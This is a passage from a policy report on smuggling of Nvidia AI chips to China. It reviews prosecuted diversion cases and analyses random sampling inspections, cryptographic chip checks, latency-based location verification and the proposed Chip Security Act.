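Lenovo's records could have been accurate, listing the chips, the price and an American buyer. Because sellers don't report domestic sales to the government, it had no record to compare with an export. Prosecutors allege that other members of the network then had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of a company that seems not to exist, and described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A customs officer who opened a box would have seen an unfamiliar brand. The identifying number in the chip would have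 been unchanged, but someone would have had to connect to the chip to read it.

If Hao Global had been required to declare its stock, the problem would have appeared much earlier. The company would have had to show thousands of chips in a data center or name the next holder. An invented name would have been exposed once someone tried to confirm the delivery with that holder.

The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it is not the value of the chips that reached China. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. A chip ledger would need to separate exported chips from those the government now holds.

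### Janford Realtor in Tampa

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports through a company called Janford Realtor. The Justice Department says the company never handled any real estate and that the defendants used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips, some of them supplied by an electronics company in Alabama. According to the indictment, they sent 400 A100s to China in two batches between October 2024 and January 2025, and routed goods through Malaysia and Thailand.

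Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. Fortune (2026) still described both attempts as alleged in May 2026.

Here it would have been enough to ask what a real estate company was doing with hundreds of AI accelerators. The seller was in the best position to ask, but prosecutors say it was one of the conspirators. A register would have helped only if someone other than the seller checked the entries. It would have listed the first 400 chips under Janford's name, and an inspector who visited Janford's office would have found neither the chips nor anywhere to run them.

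### The Singapore server case

Singapore's prosecutors accuse buyers of lying to server makers about who would use the machines. The case started with a tip-off, and Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said the United States had not made any request, according to a ministry transcript. Police arrested nine people in February 2025 and charged three of them that month.

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of the charges. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold the servers and lease them to others. Aperia's chief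 executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges against him, and the group denies the allegations, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*.

The servers went to Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that they might contain Nvidia chips and that he did not know whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025). So even the investigators could follow the machines for only one step beyond the buyer. The July 2026 police statement does not give the number of servers, but it describes charges that about S$38 million of the S$55 million Wei allegedly spent on a bungalow came from crime.

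In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be 7,336, slightly more than Hsu agreed to buy in Houston.

The server makers knew who their buyers were, but the buyers made false promises about what they would do with the servers. A sales record can't show whether a buyer kept such a promise, so someone has to return a few months later and ask to see the servers.

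### Small brokers

Some smuggling in 2024 was on a much smaller scale. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that a student had carried six Nvidia chips home to China from Singapore in his luggage. Later that year, five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had so far escaped detection during Super Micro's inspections. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in China* adds that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into the problem, and that Nvidia had in turn asked Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia.

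Interviews with smugglers are good evidence that a trade exists but poor evidence of its size, because brokers may exaggerate to impress customers or reporters. Trade records provide firmer, though partial, numbers. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts. These figures include only transactions whose paperwork openly mentioned the chips.

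Small purchases are the hardest for accounting to catch in advance. The sellers who supplied the brokers may have had no reason to be suspicious, and an exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer would have exempted the student's six and many of the single servers. Chip numbers would help mainly afterward, by letting an investigator trace one of the universities' chips back to its last recorded buyer.

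### Where record and chip parted

Prosecutors brought larger cases in 2026. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty in an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving the company's servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that American officials suspect a Thai company of passing the servers on to several Chinese customers, including Alibaba.

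In most of the earlier cases, the seller's records seem to have correctly identified the buyer. The tracking failed once the chips reached the buyer, who had no duty to show anyone what it held. The table assumes that the allegations are true and, for Megaspeed, that some chips did leave, which nobody has proved.

| Case | What the papers recorded | Where record and chip parted | Check that would have shown it |
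|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Imports by a cloud company in Malaysia and Indonesia | After import, between warehouse and data center | Totals balance to raise the question, identifier matching at every site to settle it |
| Hao Global, Houston | Domestic sale to an American company | After delivery to the buyer, before export under false labels | Site visit, or a totals balance if the buyer had to declare its stock |
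| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Sale to a company with "Realtor" in its name | After delivery to the buyer, before export through third countries | Site visit |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Sale to a company that promised to use or lease out the servers | When the servers left the buyer for Malaysia | Site visit some months after delivery |
| Small brokers | Ordinary small sales, or no surviving record | At resale or at the border | None beforehand; identifier matching if a chip turns up |

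## Checking declared chips on site

A site visit would probably have exposed most of those schemes, but a company with 100,000 chips at a large site has 12,500 eight-chip servers, and checking every one would take weeks and disturb the customers. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes checking a random sample instead. The owner declares every chip it holds, the inspector picks identifiers from the list at random, and the owner has to produce those chips.

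### How many chips to draw

Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the list are missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − f, so n drawn chips are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. The inspector detects the diversion if at least one of them is missing:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 percent chance of detection, the inspector needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up:

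| Share of chips missing | Missing at a site with 100,000 chips | Chips to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by f, the fraction of chips that are missing. That many draws will contain three missing chips on average, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of finding none. This works out to 30 draws if one chip in ten is missing and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

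The formula doesn't include the size of the site, because each draw has the same chance f of hitting a missing chip at any size. It slightly overestimates the draws needed at small sites, where the inspector soon uses up a noticeable part of the list and never draws the same chip twice. With 1 percent missing, the exact number of draws needed is 258 for a site with 1,000 chips, 294 for 10,000 and 298 for 100,000.

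The number of chips inspectors must draw depends on the share that is missing, but export enforcers may care more about the number missing. The same number is harder to detect in a larger stock. A thousand missing chips are 10 percent of a stock of 10,000, which takes 29 draws to detect, but only 0.1 percent of a stock of a million, which takes about 3,000.

Even if an inspector samples 299 of the 100,000 chips at a site and finds all 299 present, up to 1,000 of the site's chips could still be missing. At the H100's launch price, those would be worth $34 million.

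The formula assumes that chips go missing independently of one another, but smugglers usually take whole servers. An inspector who picks 38 servers and reads all eight chips in each has read 304 chips but made only 38 independent draws. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, the chance of detection is 32 percent, not the 95 percent the formula gives. It is better to read one chip in each of 299 servers, which does give a 95 percent chance.

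An honest owner's list will also contain some mistakes. If 0.5 percent of the entries are out of date, a random sample of 299 will include at least one of them 78 percent of the time, so the inspector can't assume every missing chip was stolen. A reasonable rule would give the owner a few days to produce the chip or a document that the inspector can check, such as a repair depot's receipt.

Inspectors can also spread the draws over time. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, 25 draws a month would give them a 22 percent chance of noticing in any one month, and a 95 percent chance over a year if the chips stayed missing. A modest sample may deter a cautious owner, since 69 draws give a 50 percent chance of detection.

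### What the inspector does with a drawn chip

Shavit describes two kinds of inspection. The inspector can travel to the data center, or the owner can remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. The neutral site suits owners who don't want foreign officials near their racks. But the whole server has to be shipped even if the inspector drew only one of its chips. A sample of 299 chips would be spread across nearly as many servers, so almost 2,400 chips would be out of service until the servers came back.

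The inspector compares the number in the chip with the number on the list. A match indicates that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. The inspector also reads a log of the chip's activity and looks for signs of physical tampering. Shavit includes the tampering check because someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic safeguards, but would struggle to do so without leaving damage.

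The log is there because Shavit wants to catch forbidden training runs as well as missing chips. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. The sampling formula is almost the same, but the share of chips that took part in the run replaces the share of missing chips. That share is reduced slightly because some of those chips will not have saved a fingerprint in time.

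By Shavit's figures, a training run as large as the one for PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, would occupy about 1,000 H100s for a month. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, the run uses 1 percent of them, and about 95 percent of the chips in the run would save at least one fingerprint during the month. To have a 90 percent chance of catching the run, an inspector has to sample about 245 of the owner's chips a month, or roughly 3,000 a year. If the owner has 10 million chips, the same run takes about 300,000 samples a year.

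Several owners could also split a forbidden training run, with each using only a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes that an international inspector treat all owners as one and sample from their combined stock, which takes many more draws.

### When the sample can be trusted

The inspector has to draw chips at random from the owner's list, and the owner has to hand over the list before the draw. Otherwise the owner could prepare the chosen chips or leave missing ones off the list. The owner may also worry that a foreign inspector will deliberately choose a military customer's racks and claim the choice was random. To keep either side from steering the sample, each can write down a secret number and give the other its hash, the same kind of one-way string that protects TSMC's production log in the Merkle tree proposal. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to pick the sample.

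Notice of an inspection should be short, because an owner with a week to prepare can borrow chips or buy them back. How short depends on how easily the owner can fake an identifier. If inspectors read the number in the silicon, a borrowed chip will give the wrong one. If they read stickers, the owner can print matching ones in an evening and put them on borrowed chips.

If inspectors identify servers by their stickers, a company can present the same servers at two sites. Suppose it declares 1,000 servers at each site but has only 1,500 in total. An inspector who visits one site on Monday and the other on Wednesday could find 1,000 at both if the company moved 500 servers on Tuesday and gave them new stickers. To prevent this, inspectors can pick chips from both sites at once and set a single deadline of a few hours for checking them all.

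The inspector also needs a way to tell a working chip from a replica, because the formula counts every object that passes the test as a real chip. If the test accepts replicas, the probability of finding the missing chips is zero, however many objects the inspector samples.

### The Super Micro case

The alleged scheme at Super Micro got past several of these safeguards at once. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people in March 2026: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so their roles remain alleged.

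*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how the servers reached China. Company-1, as prosecutors call the Southeast Asian buyer of the $2.5 billion worth of servers, ordered them in 2024 and 2025 and signed papers saying it was the end user. The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

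Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious and, as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center space for its servers.

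In August 2025 the compliance team audited a warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the auditors were looking at non-working replicas. EconoTimes also reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

The replicas were allegedly used again in December, when the US Commerce Department planned a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are still with the declared buyer. On December 18, the day before the visit, cameras allegedly recorded Sun and others using the hair dryer on the serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say that during the visit Sun pretended to be an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer and made false statements to the Commerce officer.

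Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a trial for November 2, 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. On October 8 Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12. It requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027.

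In June 2026 the court postponed Liaw's trial until March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for records that could help the defense (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The trial may have slipped again, since EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant. In August it said a board-led investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew about the scheme (Gerut 2026).

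### Five machines and a power cable

The number of replicas among the 2,107 servers isn't public. If all of them were replicas, switching on any one would have been enough to find one. If half were, five randomly chosen machines would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one. If only 10 percent were, 29 machines would have given a 95 percent chance.

One dead server doesn't prove that the servers are fake, because real ones sometimes arrive broken. But if 2 percent of real servers don't start, the chance that five out of five real servers fail is about 3 in a billion.

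Company-1 could have kept a few real servers near the door and led the auditors to them. Picking servers at random would have made this tactic useless. If 50 of the 2,107 servers had been real, the chance of five random picks all being real would have been less than one in 100 million. But if the auditors had announced their picks a day early and then read only the stickers, the smugglers could have put the chosen serial numbers on real servers. To rule that out, the auditors would have had to read the serial numbers from the chips.

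The auditors should also have drawn their sample from Super Micro's list of everything it had shipped, instead of from the contents of one warehouse. An eight-chip H100 server costs roughly $268,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 9,300 of them, or fewer if many had the more expensive B200. The 2,107 servers in the August count were probably part of what Company-1 bought, and the auditors needed to ask about the rest.

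A warehouse may not have enough power to run such machines. Five H100 servers need about 50 kilowatts at full load, more than many small buildings can spare. The auditors could instead have had the five chosen servers driven to the data center that Company-1 said it was leasing. If that data center had not existed, or had lacked the 21 megawatts needed for 2,107 servers, that would also have answered the question.

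Random checks don't help if the person doing them is in on the scheme, as prosecutors suggest the "friendly" auditor was. Super Micro could have reduced this risk by having its head office choose the random sample and receive the chips' responses directly instead of through the auditor. The August audit came about three months after the $510 million in servers had gone, so even a perfect check would have been too late to prevent that loss, though it could still have stopped later sales. A similar check in 2024 might have stopped most of the sales.

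A smaller case gives a similar result. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. Checking four servers picked at random from the list of 130 would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. At Megaspeed, if the 60,000 or so Blackwells that Nvidia's staff did not see in the data centers had left, two random checks would have been enough.

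### From stickers to working chips

The easiest check is to read the serial number on the server's label. This takes about a minute and needs no electricity, but it proves only that the box has the right label. The chips sit under large heat sinks, so an inspector can't read their markings without taking the server apart.

An inspector can instead switch the server on and read each chip's electronic identifier, which the replicas could not have supplied. A better-equipped cheat could defeat this check, because the identifier normally passes through software that the owner controls and can make report any number. Reading the chip through its test port avoids that software, but a dummy device that repeats a copied number could still fool the inspector.

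A cryptographic response is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. An old answer can't be reused because the random number is different each time. Shavit thought in 2023 that some AI chips might already have the necessary security features.

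The signature proves that the chip with that key answered, but not that this chip is the one in front of the inspector. A replica could pass the question over the internet to the real chip in, say, Shanghai and send back its answer. The inspector can prevent this by unplugging the network cable, or detect it by timing the answer, as in the remote location checks that some policymakers favor. A laboratory might also extract the key from a real chip and put it in a replica, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for damage too.

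Finally, the inspector can time the chip on a task. An H100 can do about a million billion (10^15) 16-bit operations a second, so a task of 6 × 10^16 operations takes it at least a minute. A processor a hundred times slower would need at least 100 minutes. The task could be multiplying large tables of random numbers, which the inspector picks on the spot so that nobody can prepare the answers.

The inspector can check the H100's results on a laptop. Multiplying two tables of 20,000 by 20,000 numbers takes about 16 trillion operations. To check the product, the laptop multiplies it by a random column of numbers, multiplies the same column by the two original tables in turn, and compares the two resulting columns. This takes only about 2.4 billion operations, and a wrong product will almost certainly give a different column.

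Running a workload on a server shows that it has the computing power of the declared model, but doesn't identify the chip. The test would not easily distinguish an H100 from an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but more memory, unless the workload also filled the memory. The workload should run on all eight chips in a server at the same time. Otherwise, one real chip could run it for each of the others in turn.

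| Check | What it takes | What it proves | How to cheat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A minute per server, no power | A box has the right sticker | Move or print a sticker |
| Electronic identifier | Power, and an adapter to bypass the owner's software | Something in the server reports the right number | Report a copied number |
| Cryptographic response | Power, a key built into the chip and the maker's public key | The chip with that key is answering now | Pass the question to the real chip, or extract its key |
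| Short workload | Power, a few minutes and a break in the owner's work | The server has the declared computing power | Use another chip with similar performance |

In a running data center, the more powerful checks can take less effort than reading labels, because the inspector can query all the sampled servers from one desk but must walk to each rack to check its labels. Reading labels is easier only when the servers are in boxes, which is also when replicas are easiest to use. A sensible inspection would request a signature from every sampled chip with outside connections cut, and run a workload on a few of them.

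### How many inspectors it would take

Shavit estimated how many inspectors an agency would need to do this worldwide. The example assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run within a month of its end. Shavit expected one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, or about four per working day, especially if owners brought the chips to a central site. At that rate, the agency would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

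The number of checks grows with the world's total computing power. Shavit's example assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the stock reaches about 50 million at the end of 2026, the same calculation gives about 390 inspectors. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips, so about 39 inspectors would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

Looking only for missing chips takes fewer people. Suppose all 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were on one list and 10,000 of them were missing. Six inspectors could check about 6,000 randomly chosen chips in a year, which would give them a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1,000 were missing, the same chance would take 60 inspectors and about 60,000 checks.

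With so many draws, errors in the list become the bigger problem. If 0.5 percent of the entries are out of date, 60,000 draws will turn up about 300 chips missing for innocent reasons and only about three that smugglers took, and someone has to follow up all of them.

Governments do very little of this work. BIS made roughly 1,000 foreign checks in 2021, across all controlled products. At Shavit's rate, the 30 officers CNAS's plan would place abroad could check about 30,000 chips a year if they did nothing else, enough to sample 299 chips from each of 100 owners.

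A small inspection staff can find missing chips with fewer checks by concentrating on buyers who look risky. Suppose new cloud companies and resellers hold 200,000 of the 20 million chips, and all 1,000 missing ones are among those. About 600 draws from that group would be as likely to find a missing chip as 60,000 from the whole list. The Super Micro case had warning signs, since the manufacturer's staff had already put holds on the shipments. Some draws should still come from the whole list, because smugglers would have good reason to work through large, reputable owners if inspectors never visited them.

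## Location checks over the network

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, and in the alleged Super Micro scheme the auditors came months after many of the servers were gone. A check over the internet can run every day, because nobody has to travel and the chip keeps working. It can help inspectors decide which sites to visit, but it can't replace a visit.

### How delay limits distance

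The inspector needs a landmark, which is an ordinary server at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector would on site, and records how long the answer took. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

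If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't there. A cheat could relay the signal by microwave at close to 300 km per millisecond, but that would raise the limit only to 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan.

The chip could be anywhere in that circle, which includes Singapore. Answers to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. Tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, promises a precision of about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*, which looks like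 a good case rather than a typical one.

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little because the owner can delay it. Suppose the signal spends 4 milliseconds in the cables and the server's software takes another 20 to pass on the question and return the signature. The inspector then knows only that the chip is within 2,400 km, a range that includes Hainan. The inspector could subtract the usual 20 milliseconds, but an owner with faster software could use the time saved to hide extra cable. Each millisecond of slack can hide about 100 km, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) in *5G CATS*. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package so that the answer bypasses the server. In their simulation, the spread in honest answers fell from 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6, which would reduce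 the length of cable an owner could hide from about 3,900 km to 260. But the design needs new chips and a private 5G cell at every site.

### What an answer tells the accountant

A quick answer confirms that a chip with a known identifier is still in roughly the right region. An accountant who closes the books for a whole country could use such answers to confirm much of the physical inventory between inspections. Here is what a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would receive from a chip whose declared site is in Johor, in southern Malaysia:

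| Where the chip is | What the landmark receives |
|---|---|
| Running in its declared rack | A signed answer within milliseconds |
| Sold to another company in Johor | The same |
| In a crate in Johor | Nothing |
| Running in Shanghai, connected to the landmark | A signed answer after at least 37 milliseconds |
| Running in Shanghai, with the landmark blocked | Nothing |
| Running in Shanghai, with its key copied to a device in Johor | A signed answer within milliseconds |

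The second row shows that the check locates a chip within a region but doesn't identify its owner. In the Singapore server case, the machines allegedly went from Singapore to Malaysia, and a 1,000 km circle around Kuala Lumpur covers both. A landmark in Singapore might have detected the move, but no landmark could have detected a change of owner within one building, so the accountant still needs a register to track ownership.

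The check is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is for 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The lower figure must be based on far fewer landmarks or on rented ones, since $1 million would pay for only 13 new landmarks for three years. Even $12.5 million a year is less than the launch price of 400 H100s.

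### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler can defeat the check by blocking the landmark's messages, because the chip computes just as well without them. The landmark gets no reply from either a blocked chip in Shanghai or one under repair in Johor, so the value of the check depends on how the inspector handles chips that don't reply.

A deadline for silent chips to respond is a reasonable compromise between ignoring silence, which would catch only careless smugglers, and counting every silent chip as missing, which would lead to accusations against honest owners every day. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, of which 200 are silent on a typical day, and an honest outage lasts ten days on average. If outages end at random, about 74 of the 200 will have been silent for more than ten days, but on average fewer than one for more than 60. If the company then secretly sells 200 other chips, a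 60-day deadline will produce a list of about 200 chips, nearly all of them diverted. This gives the smuggler two months before the chips are listed, but a shorter deadline would cause more false alarms.

New chips also need a deadline for their first response, because they often start operating one or two quarters after delivery. Megaspeed bought most of its chips in the six weeks before May 15, 2025. If Malaysia had required a first response within two quarters, the company would have had to connect or produce nearly all of those chips by mid-November 2025. That deadline would have been too late for the Super Micro servers. An inspector could instead require buyers to switch on each server at the declared site within 30 days of delivery. The non-working replicas couldn't have signed a response, so the $510 million in servers would have been overdue by mid-June, two months before the warehouse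 audit.

Someone then has to follow up on the overdue chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using the timing check first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also suggest short-notice requests to send a chip back, which a smuggler could not meet without recovering the chip. They rate timing checks as highly effective but warn that the checks reveal little about chips in shipping and storage. Grunewald works at IAPS, which has promoted the method since 2024, so the rating isn't independent.

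Under a stricter rule designed by Rajaraman and colleagues, each successful location check gives the chip a short lease to keep computing. When the lease runs out, the chip stops until the next successful check. Even when a chip is where it should be, about one answer in 1,000 arrives too late, so the inspector flags a chip only if at least nine of its last 1,000 checks failed. If these late answers are independent of one another, such a chip has about a one in a million chance of that many failures. Under this rule, a smuggler gains nothing by blocking the messages, but someone other than the owner can stop the chip.

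### The key and older chips

The last row of the table describes the most serious attack. If a laboratory extracts a chip's key, a small device in Johor can answer every challenge while the chip works in Shanghai. The key is hard to reach because it is inside the die, as James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, points out in Mulligan (2025), *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A shell company would struggle to extract thousands of keys, but a government laboratory would have a better chance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key.

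In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint, a set of small physical differences that distinguish one chip from another. They re-identified up to 100 percent of the chips in small tests. This is promising, but a register would have to tell apart millions of chips of the same model. Fingerprints could also help with older chips that can't sign a challenge in the required way, as long as someone had measured each chip before it went missing.

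Chips that can sign need new software, and an owner might reinstall an older version that lacks the check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably too weak for a treaty, so new chips could be needed. They expect ping-based tracking to take two to four years, while Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of six months. These figures probably describe different levels of security. A software update could be enough to catch ordinary resellers, but a treaty inspector has to assume that a government will attack the chip.

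### What Nvidia has built and said

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks. Google uses a similar method to protect its TPUs against theft, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia's own version is Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their chips. It uses data from the server and the delay in its communications to assess whether a chip is at an authorized location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, and that customers could use it to verify chips in BIS audits.

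The tool covers over 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed, but not American buyers like Hao Global and Janford Realtor. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove software that runs under its control. Nvidia could respond by refusing to sell more chips to a customer whose chips stop reporting, though that wouldn't deter a front company.

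The requirement is a change of course for Nvidia, which had previously opposed tighter controls, according to Bloomberg as cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October Nvidia declined to say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, and called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

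Nvidia's reported private view was more favorable than its public one. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who trained as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that he had discussed location checks with Nvidia's staff and that they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for the account, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. The account is still plausible because Mulligan had reported in May 2025 that Nvidia acknowledged that a system for sending limited location data was technically feasible.

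### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that are exported or change hands abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the Act could pass without any chip having to respond to location checks over the network.

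Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 with the original. Apart from the last row, the times run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism required on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year |
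| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requirement to use the stronger ones | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and any stronger one might not come until the end of 2030.

The March text would also require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This is stricter than CAIS Action Fund's description, which says that companies notify the authorities only if they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the March text, companies would have to report a chip that does not respond even if nobody has evidence against its owner. BIS would decide what counts as a reasonable time, and allowing too long could make the rule useless.

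Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects to the Act's long deadlines and to its use of "periodic" for inspections, which would allow predictable visits. She also wishes the Act required Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip, rather than only allowing it to. That record would amount to most of a chip register, but only for exported chips.

As of December 3, 2026, Congress had not decided whether to pass the Act. Supporters want it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and negotiators expected to release a final text in December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed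 adding a group of chip export bills, presumably including this one (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Opponents want the chip bills left out. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for a defense bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

### Would it work, and would customers accept it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any law. CAIS Action Fund objects that companies can refuse to deploy the technology and then say that nobody has tested it at scale. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, since a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show what a determined smuggler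 could do.

*The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that software checks would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is right if each fake requires opening a chip and extracting its key. If a software flaw lets someone copy the keys remotely, faking 10,000 locations may take little more effort than faking one.

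Nvidia also worries that foreign customers won't trust a chip that reports to an American company. Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, and Nvidia said the chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. If other governments share these suspicions, some buyers may turn to Huawei, even though its chips are weaker. Supporters reply that the Act rules out any requirement for a kill switch, that a landmark receives no information about the work on the chip, and that data center operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use. They also expect Washington to allow more sales to countries with a smuggling risk if it can check where the chips are.

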